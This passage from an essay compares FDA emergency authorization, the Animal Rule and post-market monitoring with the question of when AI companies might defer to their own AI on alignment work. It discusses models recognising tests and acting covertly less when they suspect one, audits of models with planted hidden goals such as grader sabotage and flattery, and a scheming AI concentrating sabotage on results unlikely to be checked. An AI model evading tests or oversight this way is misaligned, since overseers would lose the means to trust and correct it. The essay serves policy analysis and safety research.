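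These are large improvements, but the models often wrote in their reasoning that the situation might be a test. The researchers found evidence that believing this made the models act covertly less often. They therefore could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the models getting better at recognising tests rather than becoming more honest.

Other developers have seen models remark on tests too. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites Apollo's finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in an evaluation in up to a third of runs in some tests for scheming. It also cites Anthropic's report that such remarks rose from 20 per cent to 80 per cent over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Counting remarks gives only a minimum for how often models recognise tests, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

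Researchers running a drug trial sometimes check whether patients can tell which treatment they received by asking them to guess. In a similar check on AI, Li and colleagues collected 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1.

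The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each company's range the newest model did best:

| Developer | Oldest model tested | Newest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Google | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| OpenAI | 0.78 | 0.83 |

Test results can be misleading even if a model doesn't recognise every test. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it is nearly sure that a situation is real, and so would misbehave in just 1 test in 10,000. If its impressions of how real a situation is follow overlapping bell curves of equal width for tests and real use, a model that scores 0.89 could still misbehave in about 2.4 per cent of real tasks, and one that scores 0.76 in about 0.3 per cent. A thousand tests would have only about a 10 per cent chance of catching either model misbehaving. A model that scored 0.5 would misbehave equally often in tests and in real use, so the rule of three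 would apply again.

Li and colleagues' scores may not carry over directly to a company's own tests. The models were asked to judge the records, and might not think about the question while working. The researchers treat the scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, but point out that this assumes the models answered honestly. A scheming model could pretend not to recognise tests. The records of real use also came from public sources, and may differ from what a given company's AI sees.

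Developers can try to make tests more realistic, for example by taking real conversations and having the new model write the last reply. The earlier messages may still contain clues that the conversation is a test. When Li and colleagues replaced up to nine of the final messages, the style of the model that had written the original still affected whether other models took the conversation for a test. They also mention changing the part of a model's internal workings linked to recognising tests and checking whether its behaviour changes, as it did in several studies. This can reveal some dependence on recognising tests, but it can't show that researchers have found every form of that dependence.

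### Audits of models with planted goals

Researchers can measure how often auditors miss a hidden goal by planting one in a model and having other people look for it. In 2025 Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the automated systems that graded its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three that found it could study the model's internal workings and training data, while the fourth could only converse with the model.

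The experiment showed that a careful audit can work, but it covered only one model and four teams, and it is hard to repeat with the same people once they know the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 models with hidden behaviours for *AuditBench* and used an AI as the auditor. The 14 behaviours included flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and inserting weaknesses into the programs that grade an AI during training.

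The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training the model on conversations that demonstrated it or on invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger form of training, which produced four versions of each behaviour. The auditor, a small and relatively cheap model called Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each target and then submitted ten guesses. An audit succeeded if any guess was right, and they ran 16 audits of every target with each set of tools.

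The auditor found the behaviour 35.5 per cent of the time using only ordinary conversation. The best tool, which used another model to write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58 per cent. The hardest targets were those that had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training against confessing. The average success rate on these was 22.2 per cent, and no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points.

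If real schemers were as hard to find as these planted behaviours, and the company again started from a 10 per cent risk, a clean audit would leave the following:

| Audit | Hidden behaviours found | Risk left after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|
| Best tool, easiest targets | 86.6% | 1.5% |
| Best tool, all targets | 58.0% | 4.5% |
| Conversation only, all targets | 35.5% | 6.7% |
| Average of all tools, hardest targets | 22.2% | 8.0% |

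The last row is very close to the earlier example because the auditor missed 78 per cent of the behaviours. The table assumes that honest models always pass. Every model in the benchmark had a hidden behaviour, so the results don't show how often the auditor would wrongly flag an honest one.

The results also show why repeating an audit may not help much. If each audit of a hard target had an independent 22 per cent chance of success, 16 audits would have about a 98 per cent chance of finding the behaviour at least once. But success varied with the behaviour and the tools used. Using conversation alone, the auditor found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, but a habit of agreeing with users' mistakes in only 17. When the auditor also had summaries of conversations from a separate testing program, it found the habit of agreeing in 41 audits and the concern for animal welfare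 in 37. A company would therefore do better to combine audits that use different tools than to repeat the same one.

Auditors didn't always benefit from useful evidence. In one case, the target was faking solutions to programming problems by writing in the expected answers. A tool for examining the target's internal workings gave a strong clue by pointing to programming problems with fixed inputs and outputs, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and missed it. In other cases, a tool meant to make targets more honest led them to admit to faults they didn't have, and the auditor wasted time on these.

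The results of the two audit studies appear to conflict on the value of looking inside a model. The teams that could do this in 2025 succeeded, while the best tools in 2026 didn't require this access. The human teams could also search the training data, and they may have made better use of what they found than the small AI auditor did. A stronger auditor might therefore get better results. But a company deciding whether to defer would be auditing its most capable AI. The 2026 targets were all versions of an older open model, and the company's AI might hide a goal better than they did.

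### Planted goals and the Animal Rule

Drug regulators have faced a similar problem with treatments for anthrax and nerve gas. Researchers can't ethically expose volunteers to either, and attacks are too rare to provide patients for a trial. FDA's *Animal Rule Information* explains that since 2002 the agency has been able to approve such treatments based on well-controlled animal studies if these show that a benefit in people is reasonably likely. The sponsor must still show in people that the treatment is safe.

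The rule has strict conditions. Scientists must understand reasonably well how the poison or germ causes harm and how the product prevents it. The product should normally work in more than one species that is likely to respond as people do. The studies must measure something clearly related to the benefit in people, usually survival, and give enough information to choose a human dose. The FDA can't use the rule if it could approve the product on other evidence. It rarely uses the rule, and the latest approval listed in its *CDER Drug and Biologic Animal Rule Approvals*, from October 2024, is for a treatment that protects against the nerve agent soman.

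The FDA approved tecovirimat, a smallpox drug, under the Animal Rule in 2018. The drug saved most of the infected monkeys and rabbits that received it, and 359 healthy people took it in the main safety study. By the rule of three, a serious reaction that none of those people had could still affect as many as 1 in 120. That risk may be acceptable for a disease as deadly as smallpox. The monkeys had the virus that causes mpox, a related disease. In 2024 a randomised trial in the Democratic Republic of the Congo found that tecovirimat did not help people with mpox recover faster, so survival in monkeys had not predicted faster recovery in people, even with the same virus. The approval may still have been right, because smallpox is a different and deadlier disease and treatment might work better if it starts earlier.

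Models with planted goals could have a similar role for AI, but they would help validate the test rather than the AI itself. A company could show that its audit finds planted goals and then use the audit on its own AI. It would still need the results from that AI, much as a drug sponsor still needs safety data from people.

Current research falls short of most of the Animal Rule's conditions. Scientists know how anthrax kills, but nobody knows how scheming would arise in ordinary training or what it would look like inside a model. Testing on the various AuditBench models is a reasonable counterpart to testing a drug in several species, but the results differed sharply between models. Tools that worked well on models trained on documents often made no difference, or did harm, on models trained on demonstrations. In medicine, such a result would make regulators cautious about assuming that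 a drug would work in people.

The behaviours researchers plant may also be the wrong thing to measure. Most of the AuditBench behaviours appear in ordinary conversation, at least on certain topics, while a scheming model might do nothing unusual until it had a real chance to take control. A planted behaviour might also be easier to find than a natural one. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that the narrow training used to plant a behaviour leaves traces inside the model, and that a goal that developed during ordinary training might be spread more widely through it.

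A failure on planted goals is therefore more informative than a success. If an audit misses goals that researchers planted in a relatively weak model, a company has little reason to trust it with a stronger one. If the audit finds them, the test may still have been easier than the real task. Success would be stronger evidence if the audit found goals planted in many different ways, including by people trying to defeat it.

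### Carpenter and Ezell's conditions for approval

Carpenter and Ezell call the FDA's combination of compulsory testing and a veto over sales "approval regulation". They list the conditions that make it work for medicines and ask whether frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) meets them.

| Condition | Medicines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A clear product to regulate | A particular molecule or device | A model that many people can modify after its release |
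| Identifiable companies | Developers register their products and seek patents | The main developers are well known, but many other firms adapt and deploy their models |
| Tests that measure the risks | Most harms are familiar and appear often enough to count | No established signs of catastrophic risk |
| Visible testing | The regulator follows trials as they happen | Developers document tests unevenly and share little |
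| Visible development | Selling a new drug in secret is difficult | Large training projects use a lot of computing power, but smaller ones are easier to hide |
| Supporting institutions | Doctors, hospitals and insurers help to enforce the rules | Similar institutions are at an early stage |

Carpenter and Ezell see two main obstacles to approving AI the way regulators approve drugs. One is enforcing strict testing and limits on development. The other, perhaps more important, is that drug approval depends on large samples and well-defined risks, while nobody has reliable indicators of a coming AI catastrophe. People can name some AI risks but can't give them a probability, and there may be others that nobody has thought of. Tests tend to cover dangers that people have already imagined. For example, American regulators ran stress tests on financial institutions before the 2008 financial crisis,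 but did not test for a severe enough fall in house prices.

They also mention that training might teach an advanced model to behave well in tests and differently in use. The later research on models recognising tests makes this concern more serious than it was in 2024.

Early deference would make the first condition harder to meet. When the FDA approves a drug, the company has to keep making the same drug. But a company that defers to an AI lets the AI help design its successors, so a regulator who approved one model would in effect be approving others that did not exist yet. The regulator could require a new approval for each successor, but this would bring back some of the delay that deference is meant to avoid.

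Carpenter and Ezell don't rule out approval of AI. They think regulators could start with lighter rules and learn from them, as happened with drugs. American drug regulation took most of a century to develop. A 1906 law let the government act against bad drugs only after they were on sale, review before sale came in the 1930s, and proof of effectiveness became compulsory in 1962. But Carpenter and Ezell also recognize that the most severe harms from AI might happen before regulators had learned enough, and might be hard to recover from.

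### Whether an approval requirement would produce better tests

In October 2026 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton called for an FDA-style approval system for AI, Shibu reports in *He Helped Create Modern AI* (2026). According to Sky News Arabia's *"FDA" for AI: Is It a Workable Idea?*, he said that drug companies must convince the FDA that a new medicine is safe, which can cost about a billion dollars, and that AI needs at least this much.

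Supporters of such a system answer the complaint that good tests don't exist by arguing that companies will develop them once they need them to sell a product. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) takes no position on whether AI needs a new agency, but it describes producing knowledge as one of the FDA's main achievements. It cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who has written that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. Carpenter and Ezell add that a regulator usually demands more evidence than a company would choose to collect. A company with other products in development also has a reason to protect its reputation with the agency.

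Hatheway (2026) points out in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that AI companies largely test their own products, while outside auditors often lack the data and computing power they need. A regulator could make testing more independent by requiring companies to give auditors access and choosing the tests itself.

Opponents of FDA-style approval for AI think its drawbacks would be too great. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* responds to a remark by Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to President Trump, that the government might release advanced models only once they were "proven safe". The essay blames slow drug approvals for thousands of deaths and points out that a drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop, while a model may be out of date in 10 to 15 months. It also argues that a general-purpose model has too many uses for anyone to test, and that only large companies could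 afford the process. An analyst quoted by Sky News Arabia makes similar objections and would rather require companies to carry insurance against the harm their models cause.

These are good objections to reviewing every model for years before the public can use it. They apply less directly to early deference, which concerns whether a company may rely on one model for one kind of work. Speed would still matter, because a year-long review would use up the whole lead that the advocates have in mind. But the review itself can be quick. The FDA took three weeks to consider Pfizer's request for an emergency authorization. The trial took up most of the time, and Carpenter and Ezell similarly note that the main cost of approval comes from the experiments rather than the regulator's decision.

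AI Now has a different doubt. It thinks FDA-style rules work best for particular applications, because nobody can list in advance all the harms a general-purpose model might cause. Alignment research is a particular application, so a regulator could ask for evidence that the AI does it well. But a hidden goal would be in the underlying model and could affect everything the AI did.

The timing of approval also matters. *Certified Safe (2024)* proposes requiring developers of the largest AI projects to get permission twice, before a large training run and again before deployment. Unless the second permission also covered internal research, a company could trust its AI with alignment research before getting that permission.

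Drug companies also had a method ready when proof of effectiveness became compulsory, because researchers had been running randomised trials for more than a decade. AI companies have no comparable method for finding hidden goals in their models, so requiring proof that there are none might lead them to pay for research that doesn't produce a good test in time.

A regulator could begin by measuring how good the existing tests are. An outside body could prepare a set of models, some with planted goals and some without, and ask the company's auditors to identify the ones with planted goals. This would show how often the auditors missed a planted goal and how often they flagged a model that had none. The company would then have measurements of both error rates instead of guesses, though only for planted goals.

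## Limiting the permitted use and deciding who bears the risk

When tests can't rule out a serious harm, a regulator can still reduce the risk by limiting who may use a product and how. This works only if the limits hold. Even then, some of the people exposed to the remaining risk may never have agreed to it.

### The conditions of an EUA

The Congressional Research Service's *Emergency Use Authorization and FDA’s Related Authorities* explains that the FDA must attach certain conditions to an EUA and may add others. For an unapproved product, the U.S. Code requires the FDA to impose the mandatory conditions as far as is practicable in the emergency. Health workers and recipients must be told that the product has only an emergency authorization, what its known benefits and risks are, and how much is still unknown, usually through a separate fact sheet for each group. Side effects must be monitored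 and reported, and the manufacturer must keep records that the FDA can inspect. The optional conditions can limit who distributes the product, who gives it and which patients receive it.

In November 2020, for example, the FDA authorized bamlanivimab, an antibody infusion, for COVID-19 patients aged 12 and over who were mildly or moderately ill but likely to get worse. It excluded people in hospital with the disease, partly because such antibodies might harm patients who needed a lot of oxygen. Clinics could give the infusion only if they had drugs at hand to treat a severe allergic reaction and could call an ambulance.

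Limiting a dangerous product to the people at highest risk can make it worth using. Suppose a treatment halves the death rate from a disease but kills 1 patient in 1,000. If 1,000 patients each have a 5 per cent chance of dying from the disease, the treatment saves 25 of them and kills one, on average. If their chance of dying is only 0.1 per cent, it prevents half a death on average and still kills one.

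Limits on a product's permitted use do little if people can get it another way. The hydroxychloroquine authorization covered only supplies from the national stockpile, for hospital patients who could not join a trial. But pharmacies already sold the drug for malaria and lupus, and doctors could legally prescribe it for COVID-19.

### Patients who choose more risk

Two other routes let individual patients take unapproved drugs. Under the older one, expanded access, a patient with a serious disease can ask a manufacturer for an experimental drug through a doctor (U.S. Code, *General Provisions Relating to Drugs and Devices*, 2010). The doctor must find that the patient has no comparable alternative and that the drug is probably no riskier than the disease. The FDA must agree that there is enough evidence to support the use and that the use will not interfere with trials. An ethics board normally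 reviews the request too.

The Right to Try Act of 2018 removed the FDA and the ethics board from the decision. Its supporters argued that a dying person should not need an official's permission to risk taking an unapproved drug.

| | EUA | Expanded access | Right to Try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can receive the product | Any group the FDA names | Patients with a serious disease and no comparable alternative | Patients with a life-threatening disease who have run out of approved treatments and can't join a trial |
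| Who must agree to its use | The FDA | Patient, doctor, manufacturer, FDA and usually an ethics board | Patient, doctor and manufacturer |
| Minimum evidence | It may be effective | Enough to support the particular use | A completed first-stage trial, which mainly tests safety |

The Right to Try Act has made little practical difference. The FDA was already allowing about 99 per cent of expanded access requests, sometimes after asking for a safer dose or closer monitoring. The main obstacle was that manufacturers could refuse to supply a drug, and they still can. The FDA's annual summaries of the Act show that companies have supplied only a handful of drugs a year under it.

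Both routes assume that the patient bears most of the risk. Someone with a 90 per cent chance of dying within a year might accept a drug with a 20 per cent chance of killing them sooner, while another patient in the same position might refuse. But these choices can also affect other people. In 2020 roughly 90,000 Americans received convalescent plasma through an expanded access programme with no placebo group. If more of them had joined randomised trials, doctors would have learned sooner whether plasma helped.

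### Whether people could refuse a vaccine

Under section 564, recipients must also be told that they can accept or refuse an unapproved product, and what the consequences of refusing are, if any. In 2021, when employers and universities began to require COVID-19 vaccines that had only EUAs, opponents argued that this option to refuse made the requirements illegal. The Justice Department concluded that the law specifies only what people must be told and does not stop an institution from requiring vaccination.

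The mention of consequences supports this reading, since it suggests that people can lose something by refusing. Opponents replied that telling people about an option makes little sense if they would lose their jobs for using it. The rule for the armed forces partly supports them. Under the U.S. Code's *Emergency use products*, only the President can waive the condition for troops, and only by finding in writing that complying with it is against the interests of national security. It is hard to see why Congress would require this if the condition only entitled soldiers to information.

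The first EUA, issued for the anthrax vaccine in 2005, barred the military from punishing anyone who refused the vaccine, which was more than the Justice Department thought necessary. In June 2021, however, a federal judge dismissed a lawsuit by 117 employees of a Houston hospital, ruling that section 564 did not restrict private employers. The Defense Department avoided much of the problem by waiting until the day after the Pfizer vaccine gained full approval to order troops to be vaccinated against COVID-19.

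### Who pays for injuries

During the 1976 swine flu programme, people who blamed the vaccine for an injury could sue the government instead of the manufacturer. The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act of 2005 instead bars most lawsuits against those who make, distribute or give products covered by a health secretary's declaration. People can still sue over wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, but such misconduct is very hard to prove.

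Injured people can apply to a government compensation fund instead. They must apply within a year of receiving the product. The fund pays medical bills and part of their lost earnings, but nothing for pain or lawyers' fees. The scheme for routine childhood vaccines allows three years and covers pain and lawyers' fees too. By 2025 people had filed about 14,000 claims with the emergency fund over COVID-19 products, and it had paid only a few dozen. Many claims were late or lacked medical evidence, so the number of paid claims doesn't show how many people the products injured.

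The argument for the PREP Act is that companies might not supply an emergency product if one rare side effect could ruin them. The case for a generous compensation fund is just as strong, because people who accept a vaccine partly to protect others should not have to bear the cost of an injury alone. The United States protected companies much better than it protected patients.

### A vaccine that spreads

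Oral polio vaccine makes consent harder because it contains a live, weakened virus that multiplies in a child's gut, leaves in the stool and can infect other people. This often helps them, because they may become immune too. But where few people are immune, the virus can keep spreading and regain the ability to paralyse.

Nobody had detected the natural type 2 poliovirus since 1999, so in April 2016 countries removed type 2 from the routine oral vaccine. Children born later had little gut immunity to it. When outbreaks of vaccine-derived virus appeared, health workers fought them with the old type 2 vaccine, which started further outbreaks. *Impediments to Progress Toward Polio Eradication During 2014–2024* reports that cases peaked at 1,082 in 2020. Injected vaccine can't start an outbreak because it contains killed virus, but it is much worse at stopping the virus from spreading through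 the gut.

Scientists therefore altered the type 2 virus to make it less likely to mutate back, producing a vaccine called nOPV2. In the first trial, two groups of 15 adults in Antwerp each spent four weeks in a closed compound so that the virus could not escape. Recipients could not be confined this way once the vaccine was in general use.

The World Health Organization (WHO) allowed emergency use of a new oral polio vaccine, nOPV2, on 13 November 2020, before the last trials had finished. WHO's *Recommendation for an Emergency Use Listing (EUL) of Novel Oral Polio Vaccine* (2020) acknowledges several gaps in the evidence: no trial had randomly assigned people to the new vaccine or the old one, results for newborns would come later, and nobody had yet established that the altered virus was safe in pregnancy. WHO asked the manufacturer to follow up pregnant women with indirect exposure, so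 it expected the virus to reach people who had not taken the vaccine. Each government decided whether to allow nOPV2, and the contacts of vaccinated children had no say.

The safeguards relied on detecting problems early. Countries had to qualify before the Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI), an international partnership that includes WHO, let them use the vaccine. GPEI (2022) asked for detailed evidence that a country could find cases of paralysis and trace the vaccine virus. Nigeria had to meet 25 criteria, according to *Deployment of novel oral polio vaccine type 2 under emergency use listing*. Countries also had to show that they could respond to unexpected findings, and they had to wait 12 weeks after using the old vaccine before using the new one in the same area.

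Vaccination began in March 2021. Advisers then reviewed safety data from campaigns that had used more than 65 million doses in four countries. GPEI's *Independent experts advise move to next use phase* reports that they found no major safety concerns and that GPEI relaxed some of the criteria after about 100 million doses in seven countries. The restricted phase therefore still exposed a very large number of people to the vaccine.

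### What nOPV2 did

Peak, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring the Risk of Type-2 Circulating Vaccine-Derived Poliovirus Emergence*, estimated how many new outbreak strains the old vaccine would have produced in the same campaigns. They adjusted for campaign size, existing immunity and the time needed to detect a strain.

| Area | Strains from nOPV2 found by August 2024 | Expected with the old vaccine | Reduction |
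|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 18 | 76 | 76% |
| Nigeria | 2 | 24 | 92% |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | 5 | 12 | 57% |

Most of these researchers work for the Gates Foundation, which helped to fund the vaccine, and their estimate depends on a model. But the difference is large, and a separate model from Imperial College London gave a similar reduction of 77 per cent. The weaker Congolese result may partly reflect how health workers used the vaccine. Four strains seem to have begun in a province that had gone years without type 2 vaccination, and where the second round came about 12 weeks after the first. WHO's advisers recommend a gap of no more than four weeks.

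The harm fell mainly on people infected by the spreading virus. The *Summary Note for Record* (2024) from GACVS, a WHO advisory committee on vaccine safety, covers just over a billion doses given under the emergency listing. It reports five confirmed cases of vaccine-associated paralysis, which can affect vaccinated people or their close contacts. By June 2024, the new outbreak strains had paralysed 113 people. Countries had not fully investigated many of the serious illnesses reported after vaccination, so the count of five may be too low, but only a very large undercount would change the comparison. If the 76 strains expected from the old vaccine had each paralysed as many people on average as the new strains did, the total would have been about 500.

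Strains of the virus that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo also spread to seven other countries, including Zambia and Tanzania. One government's decision to use the vaccine had exposed people in countries that had no part in that decision.

Tushabe, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) examined 231 samples of the vaccine virus from Uganda in *Higher stability of novel live-attenuated oral poliovirus type 2 (nOPV2)*. Almost all had kept the protective changes. One strain from sewage had lost all the major ones by exchanging genetic material with other gut viruses, and in mice it was about as dangerous as natural polio. It did not spread widely, probably because so many children had been vaccinated. The vaccine virus was found in 84 children, of whom only seven had a confirmed dose of nOPV2, so some of the others probably caught it from someone else.

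The vaccine gained WHO's full approval in December 2023. GPEI's *Variant Poliovirus Outbreaks and the Type 2 Novel Oral Polio Vaccine (nOPV2)* (2025) reports more than 2 billion doses in over 40 countries. But the vaccine has not ended the outbreaks, and *Progress toward poliomyelitis eradication* records a rise in vaccine-derived type 2 cases from 395 in 2023 to 449 in 2024. Later figures were lower, with 151 vaccine-derived cases in the first ten months of 2025, according to The Independent's *Malawi vaccinates a new generation of children against polio*.

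The emergency listing still looks like a good decision. Contacts had not agreed to nOPV2, but they had not agreed to the old vaccine or the outbreaks either, and nOPV2 probably reduced their overall risk. Officials could judge this because they knew how often the old vaccine started outbreaks, and they could check their judgement by sequencing the virus as it spread.

### Which alignment tasks a company could confine

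Partial deference, in which a company trusts an AI with some tasks and keeps the rest under human control, is the closest counterpart to a restricted authorization. Advocates of early deference expect it to matter well before full deference. Where a failure would be obvious and do little harm, they would let people and AI systems work in parallel and compare the results rather than wait for more assurance.

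A task is easier to confine if people can check the result and undo a mistake.

| Task | Can people check the result? | Can they undo a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating a published experiment | Yes, by running it again | Yes |
| Reducing flattery in a small test model | Mostly, with several benchmarks | Yes, by deleting the model |
| Writing software that monitors other AI systems | Partly, by staging misbehaviour for it to catch | Only if they notice the flaw in time |
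| Judging whether a safety argument is sound | Often not, because experts disagree | Not if the company has handed over control because of it |
| Designing a successor's training | Only partly | Not reliably once the successor is at work |
| Deciding how fast to build stronger models | No | They can't recover a lost lead or lost time |

For the first two tasks, people could save time by checking a random sample. If an AI sabotaged 1 per cent of its results, a check of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one bad result. Because people would be checking real work, the AI could not behave well only in tests, unless it could predict which results they would check. The checkers would still have to recognise sabotage. If the AI sabotaged a single result in 10,000, the same check would include it only 3 per cent of the time. Sampling is therefore suitable only when one bad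 result does little damage.

Results can also be used outside the task for which the company trusted the AI, much as the vaccine virus spread beyond the vaccinated child. A training method that an AI developed on a small model might be harmless there but dangerous in the company's next large model. The company could have people check results before using them outside the original task. If it used only 100 of 10,000 results in training a successor, people could study those 100 closely and repeat the experiments with a different AI. This would preserve much of the speed, but a scheming AI could concentrate its sabotage on the results most likely to be chosen.

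A company least needs to trust the AI on the tasks that are easiest to confine, because control methods already work fairly well on them. Early deference would save the most time on conceptual research and the design of successor AIs, where confinement is weakest. Advocates are also unsure whether leaving the final strategic decisions to people would make an AI much safer to rely on. People who can't follow the research would have to decide largely based on what the AI told them.

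The limits might also erode if people gradually come to defer to the AI, as advocates expect they will. Unlike a drug, a scheming AI might also look for ways around the limits. Written rules about permitted tasks would not be enough, so the company would need technical barriers, such as blocking the AI's access to the computers that train its successors.

### People who cannot refuse

An obvious objection to deferring to AI early is that a company has no right to impose the risk of a takeover by a scheming AI on people who never accepted it. Nobody could opt out of such a takeover the way a patient can refuse an experimental cancer drug.

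A defender can reply that the same people also face the risk of waiting, and they didn't consent to that risk either. A rule requiring everyone's consent would forbid waiting as well as going ahead. This is a good reply, and the polio vaccine nOPV2 supports it, but it is weaker if the main purpose is to get cures sooner, since that would transfer risk to people with less to gain.

The reply shows that individual consent can't settle the matter, but not that the company should decide. With nOPV2, an international body reviewed the evidence, and governments answerable to at least some of the people affected chose whether to use the vaccine. An AI company would decide for everyone, on much weaker evidence than the record of the old polio vaccine. A government would have a better claim to decide, though it couldn't consent for people in other countries, who would face the same danger.

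Compensation can't make up for the lack of consent, since after a takeover there might be nobody to pay or receive it. Liability could still encourage care before then. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award punitive damages for smaller AI accidents that came close to an uninsurable catastrophe. This would help only if such accidents happened first and people recognised them. Protection from lawsuits on the model of the PREP Act would remove this incentive to take care.

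The fact sheet would be easier to copy. Before deferring to its AI, a company could state which tasks the AI would do without human checks, what its tests had found, what remained unknown and which alternatives it had rejected. If some details might help a rival or an attacker, the company could give those to a government in confidence.

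## Monitoring, confirming and withdrawing an authorization

A regulator that can quickly discover and withdraw a bad product needs less evidence beforehand. The cost of a false approval, A, has two parts:

A = u + (h × d)

Here h is the harm the product does each month, d is the number of months until the regulator stops its use, and u is the harm that stopping its use can't prevent. Suppose the earlier cancer drug, which would save 500 patients if it worked, would kill 20 a month if it didn't. If the regulator needs five months to find out, A is 100 and the drug needs a 17 per cent chance of working, as before. If it needs only two and a half months, A is 50 and the threshold falls to about 9 per cent. Monitoring can't reduce u, which is small for most drugs but could be nearly all the harm from deferring to a scheming AI.

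### Voluntary reports and linked records

In the United States, anyone can report a suspected side effect of a vaccine to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, which the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) jointly run. It covers the whole country, so it can pick up harms too rare for any trial to detect. But many cases go unreported, publicity can bring a surge of reports, and some of the reported illnesses would have happened without the vaccine. Dividing reports by doses therefore doesn't give a reliable rate of side effects.

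The reports can still raise a suspicion early. RotaShield, a vaccine against a stomach virus, went on sale in the United States in 1998. By July 1999 the system had received 15 reports of a dangerous blockage in which a baby's bowel folds in on itself. The CDC advised doctors to stop using the vaccine while researchers compared vaccinated and unvaccinated babies. They found that the blockage was more common in vaccinated babies, and later estimates put the increase at roughly one extra case per 10,000. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine that October.

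Linked health records are better for testing such a suspicion, because they record who received a vaccine and who later fell ill, whether or not anyone suspected a connection. In 2021 Nicola Klein and colleagues used the records of 6.2 million people who had received the Pfizer or Moderna vaccine. They compared people in the three weeks after a dose with similar people whose last dose was less recent. None of 23 serious conditions was clearly more common overall, but among people aged 12 to 39 there were about six extra cases of heart inflammation per million doses in the first week.

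### Changing or ending an EUA

The FDA can revise or revoke an EUA when the emergency has ended, when the product no longer meets the criteria, or when other circumstances make a change appropriate to protect public health. It doesn't have to hold a formal hearing first. In April 2021, for example, it revoked the authorization it had issued the previous November for bamlanivimab used alone, because new variants of the coronavirus resisted the antibody.

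### The Johnson & Johnson pause

The FDA authorized Johnson & Johnson's single-dose COVID-19 vaccine on 27 February 2021. On 13 April, Schuchat and Marks (2021), in *Joint CDC and FDA Statement on Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 Vaccine*, reported six cases of a rare clot in the veins that drain the brain, combined with low platelets, the cells that help blood clot. Americans had received more than 6.8 million doses by then. All six patients were women between 18 and 48, and their symptoms had begun 6 to 13 days after vaccination (CDC and FDA, 2021). The agencies recommended pausing use of the vaccine.

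The six clots were alarming because they occurred with low platelets, which almost never accompany such clots. Their number alone would not normally look alarming among so many people. If such clots affect 10 people per million each year, which is within the range of published estimates, about 2.6 cases would be expected by chance among 6.8 million people in any two weeks, and six or more would occur about one time in 20. American doctors knew to look for the combination because, less than a week earlier, European regulators had linked it to AstraZeneca's vaccine, which uses similar technology.

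The pause was also meant to give health workers time to learn to recognise the condition and plan for its unusual treatment, according to the FDA's explanation quoted in Pharmacy Times. The usual treatment for clots is heparin, which can be dangerous for patients whose platelets are low because of this condition. Doctors had given heparin to six of the first 12 patients described in a medical journal.

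POZ reports that the CDC's advisers met on 14 April, made no decision and arranged to meet again on 23 April. By then officials had confirmed 15 cases, all in women, three of whom had died. The CDC estimated that a million doses given to women aged 18 to 49 would cause about seven of these clots and prevent 297 hospital admissions and six deaths from COVID-19. The advisers voted 10 to 4, with one abstention, to resume vaccination, and the agencies lifted the pause that day with a warning about the clots.

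The restrictions tightened as evidence accumulated and other vaccines became plentiful. In December 2021 the CDC recommended the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines over Johnson & Johnson's. In May 2022, after 60 confirmed cases and nine deaths, the FDA limited the vaccine to adults who could not have a different one or would otherwise refuse vaccination. It revoked the authorization in June 2023 at the company's request, after the last American doses expired.

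Critics of the pause said it would frighten people away from vaccines in general. Daily vaccinations began to fall that month, but many of the keenest adults had already had a dose, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall the pause caused. Stopping did unusually little harm, because Johnson & Johnson's vaccine made up less than 5 per cent of the doses Americans had received. If it had been the only vaccine, a ten-day pause would have led to many more deaths.

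### Hydroxychloroquine

The FDA authorized hydroxychloroquine for hospital patients with COVID-19 on 28 March 2020 and revoked the authorization 79 days later, on 15 June. FDA (2020) describes the evidence behind both decisions. In March the agency had laboratory results, a brief report on 100 patients in China that didn't specify the comparison group, and a French study of 20 patients that suggested the drug helped clear the virus.

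The most important new evidence came from RECOVERY, a British trial that randomly assigned hospital patients to different treatments. On 5 June its investigators stopped assigning patients to hydroxychloroquine. Of the 1,542 patients who received the drug, 25.7 per cent had died within 28 days, compared with 23.5 per cent of the 3,132 who received only the usual care. Chance could explain the difference, but a worthwhile benefit was very unlikely, because even at the favourable end of the confidence interval the drug would have cut the death rate by only about 2 per cent in relative terms.

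The FDA also found a mistake in the original reasoning. The laboratory studies had seemed to show that a safe dose would produce enough of the drug in the lungs to stop the virus. When the agency's pharmacologists rechecked them, they concluded that the researchers had compared the wrong concentrations and that an effective dose would probably be too toxic. The agency already had the papers containing this error in March, so a closer look could have found it without data from new patients.

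Officials monitoring the drug under the authorization learned almost nothing about whether it worked. Doctors were supposed to report every patient's outcome. By late May the national stockpile had sent out about 2.4 million courses of treatment, but officials had outcomes for just 1,763 patients, and nobody knew how many courses had reached hospitals. Nearly a third of those patients had died. Most had been severely or critically ill, and without a comparison group the FDA could not tell what effect the drug had had on them.

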